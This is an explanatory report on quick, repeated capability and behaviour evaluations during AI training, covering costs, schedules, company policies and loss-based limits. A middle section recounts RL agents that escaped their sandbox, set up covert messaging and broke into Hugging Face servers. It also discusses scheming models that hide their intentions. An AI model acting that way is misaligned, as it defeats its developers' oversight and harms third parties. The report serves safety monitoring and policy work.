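# Automated, low-cost evaluations that run repeatedly during AI training

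## Why AI models are tested before training ends

Automated in-training evaluations are tests that software runs and scores on an AI model during training. A developer repeats them at intervals to find out what the model can already do and whether that ability is nearing a level that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The better-known safety tests that companies and outside groups run on a finished model shortly before its release can take weeks and draw on human experts. Tests repeated throughout training have to be quick and cheap, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

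### The stages of a training run

A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training run is the whole process that sets their values. It usually starts with pretraining, in which software feeds the model a vast amount of text, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to reduce the error. The average error is called the pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text.

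The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and act as helpful and honest assistants. In many tasks the model works as an agent, which means it runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next step. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from affecting the outside world.

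During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Each checkpoint is a working model, so engineers can load it on other machines and test it while training continues.

What testers can examine changes during training. In pretraining, the loss is always available and a checkpoint can answer short questions, but a raw model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so long practical tasks reveal little. Once RL is under way, testers can give a checkpoint the kind of work a skilled person would do at a computer. They can also study material from the run itself. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists this material in its essay *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) as the records of the model's attempts, the tasks and reward signals, and the developer's own responses to warning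 signs. The final checkpoint is the first in roughly the form that users will get.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers first test weaker models to forecast the results of the planned run, then repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. It recommended delaying or pausing a run if the results were worrying, so that the developer could study the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. It also advised companies to have other work ready for the computers that a pause would leave idle. Practice at the time fell well short of this. The paper's main example of an outside test for self-proliferation, meaning a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself, took place on GPT-4 and Claude before their wider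 release. The paper also argued against relying only on tests at the end of development, because results after a long development, and especially after safety training, may reveal little about the underlying model.

### Capabilities, behaviour and thresholds

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can exploit a security flaw in a program. An alignment evaluation, or test of behaviour, measures what the model tends to do when it has the choice. The two results can differ, because a model may be able to break into a server but never try to, or may try constantly and fail.

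Capability and behaviour call for different kinds of evidence. One verified success shows that a capability exists, and software can often do the verifying. For behaviour, Shevlane and colleagues wanted evidence from a wide range of settings, because a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down doesn't show what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent it. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are wrong. Under that rule, developers assess capability first and must then demonstrate good behaviour. Failure on a capability test is weaker evidence than success, because a different prompt might have worked. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step improved its performance considerably.

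A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability in which new abilities could cause severe harm. One is biological and chemical capabilities, and another is cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Around the same time, the company paused RL training on the latest models it intended to release.

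A threshold is a level of ability, not a score, so evaluators have to work out how test scores relate to it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that, at a minimum, the relation between a test's difficulty and the threshold should be easy to understand. The paper also distinguishes tests that show how close a model is to the threshold from tests that show only whether it has crossed it. The first kind is much more useful during a training run. If every task in a test requires threshold-level ability, scores will stay near zero until it is too late to prepare, which is why Shevlane and colleagues asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty.

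### Reasons not to wait for the final checkpoint

AI companies use their models before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, the company's staff use the model, often for coding and for research into the next model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a model with bad goals might, for example, start running unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training during this stage. A test shortly before release comes after all of this use, and some models are never released.

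Harm can also occur during training once a model moves from pretraining, where it only predicts text, to RL, where it takes actions that its sandbox may fail to contain. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the clearest case so far. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began RL runs in May and June for several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the training tasks prohibited internet access and contact between agents. But on May 12 an agent left a note for others in an internal service that supplied software packages, and on May 26 an agent used the same service to reach the internet.

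In July OpenAI tested one of these models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking tasks. Agents that were stuck on their tasks set up a shared message board and again found a way onto the internet. Looking for the answers, they then used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19.

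That September, Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The timing supports this. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, so it would not have run a release test on it, and the first signs appeared about two months before the break-in. When OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning, it found that unauthorised communication and probing of its infrastructure had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model.

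The incident does not clearly support running more capability tests. The break-in happened during a capability evaluation, and Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test could cause the harm it was meant to measure. A score for hacking skill also might not have reflected the pattern of behaviour that increased during training. Early evidence did exist, but it did not reach anyone who would stop the work. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security incident on July 5 did not know what it meant. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had seen models escaping the sandbox and let the evaluation run.

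Even if a problem has caused no harm yet, finding it late leaves the developer fewer ways to fix it. Partway through a run, the developer can repair a faulty grader, return to a checkpoint from before the problem began and continue from there. By the end, most of the computing budget is gone and a release date may be close. Testing the final checkpoint also delays the release, as Apollo Research points out, while earlier checkpoints can be tested as training continues. Companies have begun to treat continuing a run as a decision that needs its own evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier RL run.

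Apollo's essay adds a more speculative reason, which concerns behaviour more than capability. A model might scheme, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model would escape detection if people could not follow its reasoning and it misbehaved only when nobody could catch it. An earlier checkpoint might lack one of these protections, so its bad intentions could be visible for a while and then become hidden before training ends. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely enough to justify looking.

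These reasons don't require a full test of every checkpoint. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing when risk is likely to have risen, such as when a model in training passes the previous best results on general benchmarks (standard public sets of test questions). To notice when that happens, developers need an inexpensive test that they can run often.

### Who wants to know

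A verifier is anyone who checks a developer's claims about a model. The first is usually the developer's own safety team, which has to decide whether the training run should continue and under what protections. This team has the most access to the model and knows how it was developed. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace it, but suggested that the people who test models be independent of those who build them and report directly to the company's leaders.

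Outside evaluators, such as Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, check whether others can believe a developer's safety claims. A developer cannot publish its training data or its model's raw reasoning to support these claims, but an outsider can inspect the data and reasoning in confidence and report only the conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards attempts to subvert human control, whether such attempts occur in tests or in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal them. After the Hugging Face incident, METR (2026) sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, so the account of what happened earlier,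 in training, relies mainly on information from OpenAI.

A regulator needs to know whether a model falls under the law and whether its developer has met the resulting duties. This can depend on facts other than the model's ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, depends on legal thresholds for the amount of computation, unlike the company's voluntary framework. Constantin noted that the European rules may not cover the model behind the Hugging Face incident because it never left the company. According to Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, the proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would require independent verification, and OpenAI supports that provision.

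Treaty inspectors are still hypothetical, but developers now discuss agreements that would need them. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. If governments turned such limits into a treaty, an inspector would have to verify that a training run in another country had stayed below them, and the developer might have strong reasons to hide the truth.

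### What a repeated test requires

All these verifiers would like results during the training run, which imposes constraints that don't apply to a single test before release. Software has to do the scoring, because people cannot grade thousands of answers each time a checkpoint is due for testing. Shevlane and colleagues expected that certain capabilities would always need human raters or people who interact with the model, which would exclude those capabilities from automated testing.

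The result also has to arrive early enough to affect decisions. In July 2026, the agents took about a day to get from finding Hugging Face credentials to running commands on its servers. For the most severe alerts from its monitoring systems, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A capability test can be slower than that, but if a score takes three weeks, it describes an outdated version of the model.

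Computing and staff costs grow with every checkpoint tested, so each test must be inexpensive. It must also be repeatable, with the same tools and scoring each time and questions of equal difficulty that stay out of the training data. Otherwise a higher score may reflect an easier test or a memorised answer. Finally, the test must give useful results on an unfinished model. A checkpoint that scores zero because it has not yet learned to follow the instructions may still have the ability being tested, and a little more training could reveal it.

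## What an evaluation costs, how long it takes and how often it can run

Every test of a checkpoint takes computation, elapsed time and human labour, and which of these is scarcest depends on who runs the test. A large developer has plenty of computing power but is short of time and skilled staff, while an outside group with a small budget may run out of money for computation first.

### Computation

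A hypothetical training run uses 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The model has 100 billion active parameters, the weights used to process each token (a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word). Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or about 2 × 10¹¹ operations in total.

A test of 10,000 multiple-choice questions, at 500 tokens each, uses 5 million tokens and about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the training run's total. Testing an agent can take a thousand times as much computation. If a benchmark has 500 tasks, and the model makes ten attempts at each and uses a million tokens per attempt, the total is 5 billion tokens and about 10²¹ operations, which is still only a hundred-thousandth of the training run.

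To convert these amounts to dollars, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training and a quarter of that when generating text, and rents for $2 an hour. The training run would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days and cost roughly $140 million. The multiple-choice test would cost about $6 and the agent benchmark about $5,600. Real prices could differ severalfold, but neither test would be a serious expense for a developer that can afford the training run.

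The agent benchmark becomes much more expensive if poorly engineered software reprocesses the agent's whole history at every step. An agent that takes 200 steps and adds 5,000 tokens at each step handles a million tokens. Reprocessing raises the total to about 100 million, and the benchmark then uses 0.1% of the training run's compute. Developers avoid this by storing intermediate results. In a 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous agents, METR told evaluators to assume these savings when calculating computing costs.

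The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents on standard benchmarks, spent about $40,000 in 2025 on 21,730 attempts, or a little under $2 each. At that rate, 5,000 attempts would cost about $9,200, which is in the same range as the example.

An outside evaluator often pays the developer's price per token, which is higher than the cost of the chips. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, one round of the agent benchmark costs $50,000, and 13 weekly rounds cost $650,000. In a 2025 call for proposals on capability evaluation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. Four rounds would use up the smallest of these grants. Free access would remove most of the difference in cost between an outside evaluator and the developer, but the evaluator would then depend on the developer's goodwill.

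The cost of computation can limit large developers too, because stronger models need longer tests. METR sorted its tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level four times as long as the one below. It advised budgeting at least twice the cost of the human labour for computation on each attempt. At an assumed $100 an hour, that means at least $100 for a half-hour server repair and $25,600 for a 128-hour task, such as finding a weakness in a network, writing a worm that exploits it, and turning the network into a botnet (a group of hijacked computers). Ten attempts at each of 20 such 128-hour tasks could cost $5.1 million. A company could pay that once during a $140 million training run, but 13 weekly rounds could cost almost half as much as the training.

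### Elapsed time

At 50 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens takes more than five and a half hours. About 500 chips can run all 5,000 attempts at once and finish the benchmark in that time, while 50 chips running 500 attempts at once take about 56 hours. The chip-hours, and so the cost, are the same either way. Adding chips can't make the benchmark finish faster than its longest attempt, because an agent has to see the result of one step before it chooses the next. Answering a multiple-choice question takes only about ten seconds, so 50 chips can answer 10,000 of them in a few minutes.

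The software around the model can also slow down an evaluation. In a programming benchmark, each attempt needs its own copy of a project, and a computer has to run the project's tests to check the result. Even so, in 2025 the research institute Epoch AI ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix problems in real software, in about an hour on one machine. That machine only hosted the projects and ran their tests, while the models ran elsewhere. An evaluation of this size could run daily during training.

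The METR protocol takes about a month. METR designed it for a small team with a budget of a few million dollars, and called it relatively cheap compared with training a frontier model. On the assumptions above, a $3 million evaluation costs about 2% as much as the training run. A developer could afford to use it once or twice during training, but each evaluation would take about a third of a 90-day run.

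### Human labour

Most of that month goes on work that people do before and after the model attempts the tasks. Before the test, the team has to bring out the model's best performance by improving its prompts and tools, and sometimes by training it on a separate set of practice tasks. METR suggested that the team can stop when another team could not quickly and predictably get better results. After the test, someone reads the record of every attempt that did not earn full marks and works out why it failed. If the cause was a faulty task or a bug in the scoring software, the low score does not measure the model's ability.

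In the example above, if half of the 5,000 attempts fail and a person spends ten minutes reading the record of each failure, the work takes about 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. Ten minutes is very little for a record of a million tokens, which is about 750,000 words. Nobody can do this every week, so a developer who tests repeatedly has to leave most of the records unread or give them to another AI model. METR expected that later versions of its protocol might automate part of the checking. An AI reader would roughly double the tokens the test processes, which a developer can easily afford, but the developer then has to find out how often the AI reader is wrong.

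A team has to build a benchmark and remove its faults only once, and testing each new checkpoint then takes little extra effort. But benchmarks become less challenging as models improve. Open Philanthropy gave the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems on which the best models scored below 2% at its release. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had reached 25%. As this happens, evaluators have to build harder tests, which usually also take longer to run.

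Studies with human participants need the most labour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design for measuring whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Novices attempt a simulation of the important steps, some with access to the model and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. Paying 100 people $30 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $120,000, excluding the laboratory and its staff. A large developer can afford this but can't speed it up much, because each participant needs 40 hours no matter how many are hired. Each round also needs new participants, since anyone who has done the simulation is no longer a novice. Such a study can examine only one or two checkpoints in a training run, so the choice of checkpoint matters a lot.

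Staff time can limit how often evaluations run, even at a well-funded company. The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, required evaluations every three months. In the policy's first year, one round finished three days late because staff were still improving their methods for bringing out the model's abilities. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

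### How much training passes unexamined

If training continues during a test, the checkpoint behind the latest result can be as old as the interval between tests plus the time one test takes. With weekly testing, a two-day test leaves up to 9 days of training without results, and a 30-day test leaves up to 37. In a 90-day run, those gaps are 10% and 41% of the training.

| Length of one test | Longest unexamined stretch, testing weekly | Longest unexamined stretch, testing daily |
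|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 7 days | about 1 day |
| 2 days | 9 days | 3 days |
| 30 days | 37 days | 31 days |

The 37 days also depend on the developer starting a new 30-day study every week, so that four or five are always under way, each with its own team. If a single team ran one study after another, the gap would grow to 60 days. If the first study began on day 30, the second would describe the model from day 60, and its result would arrive on day 90, just as the run ended.

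Testing more often helps much less when the test is long. Going from weekly to daily tests cuts the delay from 7 days to 1 for an hour-long test, but only from 37 days to 31 for a month-long study. To reduce the delay much further, the developer would need to start the study earlier or make it shorter. For this reason, METR wanted cheaper approximations to its protocol, with a roughly known relationship to the full version, so that evaluators could keep the full version for the most important decisions.

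### Pausing the run or testing alongside it

A developer could remove part of the delay by stopping the run until the evaluation result is ready. At the prices above, 32,000 idle chips cost about $1.5 million a day. A two-day pause after each of the first 12 weeks would cost $37 million and lengthen the run from 90 days to 114. Testing a saved checkpoint while the run continues needs only about 50 extra chips.

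On cost alone, there is no reason to pause training during a routine test. Pausing loses two days of computing even if the model passes, while continuing loses two days only if the model fails and the developer has to go back to the tested checkpoint. Continuing is therefore cheaper unless failure is certain. Giving the idle chips other work would narrow the difference, but that work would have to be as valuable as the training it replaced.

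The argument for a pause therefore rests on the harm that could happen during the wait, which depends on the stage of training. During pretraining, the main danger is that someone steals the weights. METR treated merely possessing a model's weights as something that might need its own capability threshold. During RL, each day gives the model another chance to leave its sandbox, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026. It makes sense to continue pretraining during a routine test, and to pause RL if a quick test gives a worrying result. The point between the two stages is a good time for a longer evaluation, because the developer can still change its plans for RL and use the chips for another project in the meantime.

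Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed pausing much earlier. He argued that developers using a new algorithm or dataset should first train with far less computation than the best existing model needed, then stop and measure the result. If the model is already better than its predecessors at that stage, its abilities could be about to jump suddenly, and the developer could end the run. Stopping after 1% of the example run would put only $1.4 million of computing at risk. But some abilities appear late in training, as Hillebrandt acknowledged, so a reassuring early result can't replace later tests.

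Companies have also begun to consider delays between training runs. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out voluntary steps that Anthropic, the company he leads, was taking. One was to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic planned to use the time to protect its models' weights and do alignment research. Six weeks is also long enough for an evaluation as slow as METR's.

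The same article describes a related idea from Amodei that Kaplan supports. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a number of days before using it for research into more capable AI. Evaluators could test the model during the wait, and no training run would have to stop. The wait would not reduce danger during training, however, and a few days would be enough for automated tests but not for a study with human participants.

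### Testing schedules in company policies and law

The first company policies tied testing to effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods. If a new method gets the same ability from half the computation, a run that uses it counts double. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's policy of the same year called for them at every fourfold increase, including during a run, and at least every three months. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

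Multiples like these leave long gaps between tests late in a run. If the example run uses computation at a steady rate, it reaches a quarter of its total on day 22 or 23 and quadruples that amount only on day 90. A rule that requires a test after each fourfold increase could therefore leave more than 67 days without one. The gap would be 45 days under a twofold rule and 75 days under a sixfold rule. Anthropic's three-month limit would not have shortened these gaps, because the whole run fits within three months.

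A developer can justify a wide gap between tests if they give warning early enough. Under Anthropic's original policy, a model that passed was supposed to need about six times its effective compute to become dangerous. This buffer meant that the next test, due after a fourfold increase, would come first. In 2024 Anthropic reported that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought the risk was small as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale. But without a reliable buffer, nobody could say that a fourfold interval was short enough.

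Anthropic's fourfold rule no longer applies. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains no such multiple in its sections on safety recommendations, risk reports and governance, and sets no fixed interval there for tests during a training run. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a 90-day run could begin and end between two reports. Each report covers every model that the public can use, as well as internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. These include at least any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

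Internal models are also subject to a shorter deadline. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic makes this determination itself, and the policy sets no deadline for it. The rule covers only models in internal use, so it doesn't apply to a checkpoint that is still in training. Anthropic may well test its checkpoints more often than its policy requires. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a review before internal deployment and the monitoring of models during training. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, which is a reason to avoid long gaps between tests.

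Anthropic loosened the schedule partly because it no longer trusts fixed tests to settle the important questions. In February 2026 the company said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A schedule is easier to enforce and more meaningful when each test ends in a pass or a fail than when staff have to weigh many kinds of evidence.

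OpenAI's policy separates routine tests from slower ones more clearly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated evaluations, which OpenAI built because it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Experts also carry out "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. The announcement gives no interval for either. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, so OpenAI has to find out during development whether a model has reached it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. The new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computation. By comparison, running the agent benchmark from the example every day would add less than 0.1%.

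Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework links the frequency of its tests to the speed of progress. It describes early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold low enough to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. In principle this deals with the weakness of a fixed multiple, but the company has to estimate the speed of progress correctly, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

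The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the tests that this kind of monitoring needs. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. These need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The developer chooses the trigger points, which can depend on time, training computation, stage of development or wider access to the model. One company could therefore test every week and another only at the end of pretraining, and both could argue that their trigger points were appropriate.

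### Why computation is a weak trigger

Computation is an attractive trigger because developers know it in advance and can measure it exactly. Outsiders can also estimate it from the number of chips and the length of a run, without seeing the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models, and therefore which safety duties apply.

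In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many of them far fewer. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they came out. The figures include RL as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post.

In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models using more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that one of them, Fable 5, might have needed 3 × 10²⁶, and that methods available since then give about three times the ability per operation. If both guesses are right, a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations, which would put it right at a legal threshold that Fable 5 exceeded.

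According to 凤凰网, Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid improvement in algorithms, which has contributed more to the growth in ability than computation has. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. He still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial training data and RL. A count of the operations in one run therefore leaves out much of the computation that went into the model.

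Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. In a footnote to its policy, it gives an illustration in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about two years, and the lower threshold would then be as weak as the present one is now. If efficiency improved twice as fast, this would take about one year.

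Effective compute is meant to solve the problem by counting better methods as extra computation. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so testing after every fourfold increase would mean a test about every seven and a half months. If only computation counted, the tests would be 15 months apart. If AI doubled the speed of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and a test would be due about every four months.

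Effective compute is hard to measure. A developer has to compare how much computation the old and new methods need to reach the same result. The answer can depend on the model's size and the ability being tested, since a method that makes a model much better at programming may do little for its knowledge of biology. An inspector who can count chips still can't calculate effective compute without learning about the developer's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. OpenAI also observed in 2025 that progress in reasoning allowed it to improve models without major new runs. A small amount of RL could then add more ability than a large amount of pretraining, and a trigger based on any count of operations would miss that gain.

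The amount of computation used in training can still set a minimum requirement for testing, since a very large run is worth testing whatever methods it uses. But a small run may also need tests, and deciding when to run them requires some direct measurement of what the model can do.

### Testing more often near the frontier

Hillebrandt observed in 2023 that developers tested early in training, or at steady or even lengthening intervals. He wanted the intervals to shrink exponentially as a model approached the performance of the best existing one. Software would run the tests and stop training if it found a sudden jump in performance or if the model seemed likely to far surpass the best existing one. This reasoning is sound where the danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had. A checkpoint well below the best model's performance probably resembles models people have already studied,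 so frequent testing at that stage would reveal little.

His numbers are out of date. He suggested shortening the intervals after 10²² operations, which the example run would reach in its first 13 minutes. He also wanted no run to exceed 10²⁶ operations, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have stayed under that limit while still advancing the frontier. A schedule based on performance instead of computation avoids both problems. A developer might test every week until a checkpoint comes close to the best earlier model on a broad set of questions, and every day after that.

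A large developer can afford the computation for daily testing. Running the example's agent benchmark on all 90 days would cost about $500,000, or less than 0.4% of the cost of the run. An outside evaluator that pays $10 per million tokens would need $4.5 million, so it could test daily only with free access or a much smaller test. Daily testing would also produce more false alarms unless the developer allows for chance variation. If a false alarm stopped training automatically, it would cost $1.5 million for each day the chips were idle, far more than an alert that leads to a quick second test.

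The more serious limitation is that "near the frontier" is hard to define for dangerous abilities. A model can be average on general benchmarks and the best in the world at finding security flaws, especially if its RL focused on programming. A schedule based on general performance would keep that model on weekly tests while its ability to find flaws moved ahead. Developers would need a separate measure for each danger they track, cheap enough to run at every checkpoint. Frequent testing also can't shorten slow evaluations. If a study of biological risk takes 30 days, the developer has to start it at least 30 days before it expects to need the answer, when the model is still some distance from the frontier.

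## Training loss and other measurements a run already produces

The easiest evidence to collect about a model in training is a by-product of the training itself. During pretraining, software calculates the loss on every batch to adjust the weights. During RL, it stores a score for every attempt and usually a record of what the model did. Developers collect this data for engineering reasons, whether or not anyone is running a safety evaluation, so it could help fill the long gaps between slower tests.

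### How to calculate loss

Before each token of a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second and so on, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model has read "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.1, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average, the loss, is 2.00. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

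Perplexity is e^L, which is 7.4 in this example. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Researchers often report L itself as "log-perplexity".

Bits per byte expresses the same result per byte of text instead of per token. The three predicted words and the spaces before them are 22 bytes long. Their total loss of 5.99, divided by ln 2, is 8.6 bits, or 0.39 bits per byte. A compression program that used the model's predictions could therefore store those 22 bytes (176 bits) in about 9 bits. Because a better predictor is also a better compressor, AI researchers use the two words almost interchangeably.

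Loss on the training text costs nothing to measure, but it is hard to interpret. It falls when the model memorises repeated passages, and it jumps when the developer changes the mixture of text, for instance by adding more code late in pretraining. Developers therefore also measure loss on held-out text, a fixed sample kept out of the training data. The model generates no text during this test, so there are no answers to grade, and it can process many tokens of the sample at once, as in training. With the prices and the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier cost example, a held-out sample of 10 million tokens would take about 1.4 hours on one chip and cost less than $3, so a developer could repeat the test every hour of the run.

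### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on loss

Companies long treated their losses as secret, but on November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its own, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI development mostly consists of training a very good compressor and then harnessing the resulting intelligence. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Publishing the values gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thought the need for common standards outweighed that.

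OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured perplexity on internal code that it holds out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code (a perplexity of 2.7). GPT-4 reached about 0.91 (2.5), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 (2.1) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These perplexities are much lower than in the chocolate example partly because code is more predictable than conversation.

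Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. That range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model would typically give the correct next token of OpenAI's code a probability of about 50%. He does not know what the new abilities will be, and says that developers may not yet be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to become better at recognising tests.

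This combination leads him to propose common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. There would be several limits, and the milestone for passing the first might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

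Loss has a clear advantage over a count of operations as a trigger, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss even if the developer uses no additional computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity. Loss also never saturates the way a benchmark does. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

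*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Losses are hard to compare between companies, are detached from evaluations that anyone could act on, and leave out advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low losses can go, either.

The lowest achievable loss is unknown, so it is hard to judge how large an improvement is. Some of the loss comes from choices in the code that no model could predict, such as an arbitrary variable name. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the loss that a model could still eliminate if the unpredictable part were 0.5, but only 9% if it were 0.1.

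### The faster fall since early 2026

Two days after OpenAI's publication, METR posted *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analyzes the losses of 13 models. It fits two connected straight lines to the losses, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it.

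Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but about 140 days at the new one. A developer who set an alert threshold expecting the old rate could therefore reach it more than two years earlier than planned.

The two lines show the change but not its cause. A release date can come long after training, so a company that began releasing its models sooner would appear to improve faster for a while. More computation or better methods would also produce the same curve, but how long the fall can continue depends on which of them is behind it. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the two. Since all the models after the break come from less than a year, a straight line through them is a weak basis for predicting 2027.

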